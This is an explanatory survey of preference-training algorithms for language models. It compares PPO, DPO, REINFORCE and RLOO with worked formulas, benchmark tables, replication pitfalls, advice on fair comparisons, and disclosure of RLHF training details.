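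People can also do the grading. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a 2025 test of freelance projects in which a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Epoch AI graded models' work by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

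Human checks of ordinary chat answers can be inexpensive, unlike expert grading of long projects. *AlpacaFarm* paid 30 cents per comparison in 2023. At that price, having three people compare two answers to each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would cost about $725.

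## Comparisons of two training algorithms, PPO and DPO

Like the choice of judge, the choice of baseline and the effort spent tuning it can skew a result. In 2023, DPO appeared to match or beat PPO with much less effort. A year later, researchers who tuned PPO more carefully, or gave both algorithms the same labels, found PPO ahead, though often by a small margin.

### PPO's clipped update

PPO usually adjusts the policy several times on each batch of scored answers. For each token, it estimates the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than a second network, the value model, had expected. Training tries to raise

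min(f × advantage, clip(f, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where f is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function moves any f outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearest end of that range.

Suppose ε is 0.2, a token had a probability of 0.10, and its advantage is +1. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further doesn't, so this batch can't raise the probability much higher. If the advantage is −1, the gain stops once the probability has fallen to 0.08. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an update has moved the probability the wrong way. If a token with an advantage of −1 has risen to 0.15, the unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped one is −1.2. The objective uses the lower value, −1.5, so lowering the probability still increases the objective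 and training can correct the mistake. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) calls the result a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective.

PPO's clip limits how far one batch can move the policy, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model overall. PPO also needs a lot of memory. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note in *Back to Basics* that it can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value model.

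### The DPO loss

DPO needs only the policy and the starting model. Its derivation begins with the best policy under the KL-penalized objective, for which r = β log(q/π₀) + β log Z. Nobody can compute Z, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, and both answers to a prompt have the same Z. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

r(A) − r(B) = β log(q(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(q(B)/π₀(B))

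Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, π, in place of q and inserted this difference into the usual loss for a reward model. If the rater preferred A, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

Suppose the log-ratios are +2 for A and −1 for B, so A is now 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start and B is 0.37 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the difference in implied rewards is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A is then σ(0.3) = 57%, and the loss is 0.55. For a prediction of 90%, the gap between the log-ratios would have to be 22, which means the ratio of A's probability to B's would have to grow to about 3.5 billion times its starting value.

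Only the gap between the two log-ratios matters, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give 57%, although both answers have become less likely and their lost probability has gone to other text. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with three possible answers, which start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset holds one comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. A policy that gives the answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 achieves the lowest possible DPO loss, even though no rater saw the third answer. The KL-penalized objective rules this policy out because the third answer started with a probability of zero.

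The example shows that the loss permits such a policy, but training may never reach one. Still, in a small experiment by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised an answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the data. PPO's reward model also scored some missing answers too highly, but the KL penalty limited the effect.

### Early results in DPO's favor

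Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO was trained directly on the true reward. This should have raised doubts about those PPO runs, because the optimal policy for their training objective earns the most true reward possible at its level of divergence. PPO must have fallen short of that optimum.

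GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written references 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People who compared the two directly chose DPO's in 58% of 272 responses, with a margin of error of about six points.

The third test, on Anthropic's dialogue data, had no working PPO baseline. The researchers downloaded a PPO model from a well-known source but found no prompt or sampling setting with which it beat the pretrained Pythia model they had started from. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. They also lacked the model that had written the dataset's replies, so they fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred replies as a stand-in for π₀.

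Xu and colleagues later found that this kind of mismatch affects DPO's results. When they applied DPO to a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, the resulting model gave safe replies 55.4% of the time. The rate rose to 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe replies from the preference dataset. A DPO result can therefore depend on a starting model that the dataset's owner has not released.

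### PPO after tuning

Xu and colleagues asked why ChatGPT and Claude were trained with a reward model when the best academic results often came from DPO. They suspected that academic researchers had tuned PPO poorly. They tested three changes on a 34B Code Llama model: rescaling the advantages in each batch, using larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy. The figures below are for introductory problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks. A problem counts as solved if any of the model's five programs works.

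| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| PPO, baseline settings | 18.0% |
| + rescaled advantages | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% |

A researcher who stopped at the baseline settings would have concluded that PPO ruins a programming model.

In dialogue, with a 7B Llama 2 model, GPT-4 rated tuned PPO's answers better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, with 28% ties. The gap was smaller against an iterative version of DPO, which trained on its own new answers after a reward model labeled them. GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better in 36% of those comparisons and worse in 28%.

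The largest difference was on CodeContest, a set of harder programming problems. PPO solved 22.4%, the supervised model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. These results are weak evidence about learning from preferences, because PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, with no learned reward model, while ordinary DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. DPO's training also failed, and after one pass through the data the model was writing meaningless code. Xu and colleagues studied the effect of different settings for PPO, whereas for DPO they varied the data and the starting model, so the comparison may have favoured PPO.

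### The same labels for both

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave both algorithms the same labels and starting model, the 13B Tülu 2. They averaged scores over six categories, including reasoning, coding, safety and instruction following. The supervised model scored 56.8 before preference training.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (users' votes) | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
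| Chatbot Arena, 2023 (visitors' votes) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic dialogue (hired raters) | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar (model-generated) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (model-generated) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO with all five training datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. Its lead was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO in truthfulness. Changing the dataset moved DPO's score by up to 6.3 points. Some of that range comes from Chatbot Arena, because training on its votes made the model much less safe, but DPO's scores with the other four datasets still differ by up to 4.3 points.

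The contribution of each change is clearest on UltraFeedback. Training the supervised model with DPO on this dataset added 4.2 points, switching to PPO added another 1.2, and replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one added 0.6. DPO alone therefore achieved about 70% of the total gain. GPT-4 both rated the responses in UltraFeedback and judged AlpacaEval, which may have slightly inflated UltraFeedback's advantage over other datasets.

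PPO also led with an 8B Llama 3 model, 64.9 to 64.1. These scores come from the paper's table, although a sentence in its text gives the opposite result. With the larger reward model, adding mathematics and coding prompts to the training mixture lowered the 8B model's average from 65.8 to 58.9. The same change lowered the 13B model's average by only 0.4 points.

### Simpler reinforcement learning

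Ahmadian and colleagues argued that RLHF doesn't need most of PPO's components. Game-playing programs start by acting at random, so a large update can ruin their policy, but a language model starts from a good policy. In their experiments, PPO's clip, which limits the size of updates, took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved the reward.

Researchers went back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that treats a whole answer as one action and needs no value model. A variant called RLOO generates several answers to a prompt and gives each one a signal equal to its reward minus the average reward of the others. If four answers have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the answer with 6 gets a signal of 6 − 2 = +4, the one with 3 gets 3 − 3 = 0, and those with 2 and 1 get about −1.3 and −2.7. The policy becomes more likely to write answers with positive signals and less likely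 to write those with negative ones.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's output to the human-written summary or to the preferred reply in Anthropic's data.

| Algorithm | Reddit, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

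PPO looks like another weak baseline in the dialogue results. The Llama model's replies averaged 16.5 tokens after PPO, compared with 104.4 after DPO and 60.6 after RLOO. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test, with a Llama model of the same size, the same dialogue data and GPT-4 as the judge. Their DPO model won 55% of comparisons with the preferred replies, not far from the 61.9% here, but their PPO model won 57%, slightly more than DPO.

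REINFORCE did about as well as Xu's tuned PPO, so the best-supported argument for it is that it is simpler and easier to get right. The evidence that it can outperform PPO is weaker. RLOO also takes more time to generate answers, which may account for part of its lead over REINFORCE. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't check GPT-4's judgments against human judgments or study overoptimization.

### Fresh answers and fixed data

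PPO and DPO use different losses, and PPO learns from answers the policy has just written, while DPO usually learns from a fixed dataset. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the data by using the same loss throughout. This was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the log-ratios toward a fixed target. One set of policies learned from existing pairs, and the other from fresh pairs labeled by a preference model trained on the existing ones, so neither set had extra information about what the rater wanted.

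At the same KL divergence, training on fresh answers generally gave a higher win rate than training on fixed data, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. Tuning doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers varied the learning rate, penalty and length of training for fixed data, but used a single configuration, tuned on the Reddit task in earlier work, for fresh answers.

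They then tested possible causes of the gap. To see whether fresh answers help by covering a wider range, they saved every pair from a fresh-answer run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. This helped little, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it nearly closed the gap. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the original run exactly, and a little shuffling did no harm, so it seems to matter that the answers come from a policy close to the current one. Better answers didn't help much either, since policies trained on pairs written by a finished, high-scoring policy improved only slightly on the supervised model.

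The policies trained on fixed data wrote worse answers than the others, even though they were better at picking the preferred answer from a pair in the dataset (60% to 70% accuracy, compared with about 50% or less). The preferred answers in the dataset also became less likely during training, especially with fixed data, and the DPO loss allows this to happen too.

The policies had only 770 million parameters, and an 11B model replaced the raters. But the result is consistent with the smaller gap that Xu and colleagues found for iterative DPO, and with the gain from a second round of DPO in the 2025 study of Reddit summaries. Much of PPO's apparent advantage probably comes from training on newly generated answers, which DPO can also do.

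### The comparison in 2026

Researchers were still revising both algorithms in 2026. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative to PPO's clip, and Lambert cites newer reinforcement learning methods such as DAPO (2025) and group sequence policy optimization (2025). *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) treats the difference between RLHF and DPO as still unexplained.

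The line between the two has also blurred, because researchers such as Oh and colleagues now run DPO on fresh answers.

The 2024 comparisons used models of at most 34 billion parameters, and most had 13 billion or fewer. They are good evidence that well-tuned PPO can beat ordinary DPO on the same labels, by about a point on broad benchmarks, but they are a poor guide to which algorithm would work better on a leading model today.

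### Repeating the Reddit experiment

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's Reddit experiment with openly available Pythia models. They trained models of three sizes, with four random seeds per size, and listed more than 20 details that a reader of the original paper could easily get wrong.

Some of these details are small. Programmers often use one special token both to mark the end of a text and to fill unused space in a batch. Training ignores that token as filler, so the model never learns to stop, and its summaries run on. Dropout, a common technique, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The same policy then gives the same token different probabilities on two passes, so PPO's ratio f differs from 1 before any update. Rescaling the rewards in each batch made summaries shorter and lowered the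 win rate, but it made little difference among summaries of similar length. A researcher who ignored length could have mistaken the lower win rate for a change in quality.

The replication largely succeeded. Win rates rose with model size, and GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B model's summaries over the references nearly 80% of the time. PPO's summaries also beat those from supervised fine-tuning when their relative lengths were the same.

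However, two of the 1B runs failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and their models ran words together without spaces and won less than 20% of comparisons. Yet both runs had earned more of the KL-penalized reward that PPO maximizes, so choosing the best seed by reward would have selected a failed model.

Other groups' results on the same Reddit task show how loosely the name "PPO" defines a baseline.

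| Study | Policy | Judge | PPO's win rate over references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | GPT-4 | 57% |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-4 | 67.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-3.5 | nearly 80% |

Differences in the starting models and judges account for some of this spread, but it is several times larger than the gap between PPO and DPO within either of the first two studies (four points in one and one point in the other).

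### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should tune both algorithms equally, trying the same number of settings for each and choosing among them using prompts outside the final test. Results with default settings are also worth reporting. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned DPO, and a method that works at the first attempt is valuable to a small team even if an expert could do better with PPO.

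It is easier to give PPO and DPO the same labels than the same amount of computing, because PPO trains a reward model and generates answers throughout training, and DPO does neither. If the computing budget is fixed, the natural comparison for PPO is iterative DPO, which uses the computing that DPO saves to generate new answers. PPO can also learn from prompts that have no labels. Ivison and colleagues used PPO with a 70B reward model and prompts from the training set of a school mathematics benchmark, and raised the supervised model's score on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. A comparison that limits PPO to the labeled prompts leaves out this benefit.

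Ivison's five results are just consistent enough for their average to be statistically significant (p is about 0.04), but that test doesn't measure how much a score changes when the same training is repeated. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of one point, it would take about 32 runs of each algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7-point difference on a single dataset. Few groups could do that many runs, so for gaps this small, agreement across datasets and laboratories is a more realistic source of evidence.

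A strong supervised baseline also shows whether either algorithm improves on supervised training. On the introductory APPS problems, Xu's 7B PPO model solved 29.4%, iterative DPO 20.9% and the supervised model 30.0%, so PPO beat DPO without improving on the supervised model. When PPO fails to improve the answers, best-of-n with the same reward model helps find the cause. If best-of-n does improve them, the reward model is useful and the problem is in PPO's training.

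Finally, researchers should compare policies at matched KL divergence and at several points in training. Otherwise they may measure one algorithm near its best performance and the other after overoptimization has begun. Matching KL divergence works for comparing two trained policies but, as Gao and colleagues found, not for comparing a trained policy with best-of-n sampling.

### Disclosure

Huang and colleagues could repeat the 2020 experiment because OpenAI had released its comparisons and code. They still had to guess at some steps, and the code contradicted the 2020 paper on how to initialize the reward model.

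Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed auditing and disclosure standards under which companies would publish details of their RLHF training so that outsiders could hold them to account. They also surveyed RLHF's problems and classified each as tractable, meaning that better methods could solve it within RLHF, or fundamental, meaning that it requires a different approach or other safety measures to compensate. They admit that the distinction between the two categories is not sharp.

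By this division, 14 of their 23 problems are tractable. These include careless raters, reward models that generalize badly, and difficulty in optimizing a policy, where results are sensitive to initialization and hard to reproduce. The dispute over PPO and DPO belongs with these tractable problems. The other nine problems are fundamental. Among them are that people can't judge difficult work and are easily misled, and that one reward function is used for a diverse society.

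A better algorithm can't fix the fundamental problems, because they affect the labels. In one of the survey's examples, an action of type A is always worth 1 to a rater. Type B is worth 10, but 60% of the time raters overlook its value and count it as 0. PPO and DPO would both learn to prefer A because it wins 60% of comparisons, even though the value raters assign to B averages 4.

Outsiders can see many of these problems only if a company describes its data. The InstructGPT paper explained how OpenAI screened its raters, so Casper and colleagues could point out that the company had chosen people who agreed with its researchers. They also warn that paying raters per example encourages them to cut corners, and that treating disagreement as noise lets the majority's preferences override the minority's. To check for either problem, an outsider would need to know how the company paid its raters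 and combined their choices.

Companies have been selective about what they publish. OpenAI described InstructGPT's data and raters in some detail in 2022, but gave a much less complete account of its 2025 GPT-4o update. Google DeepMind deliberately left details out of its 2026 paper on using fewer labels. Academic and open-source groups publish much more. Ivison and colleagues released their code, models and datasets, and Huang and colleagues also released records of their training runs, including failed ones.
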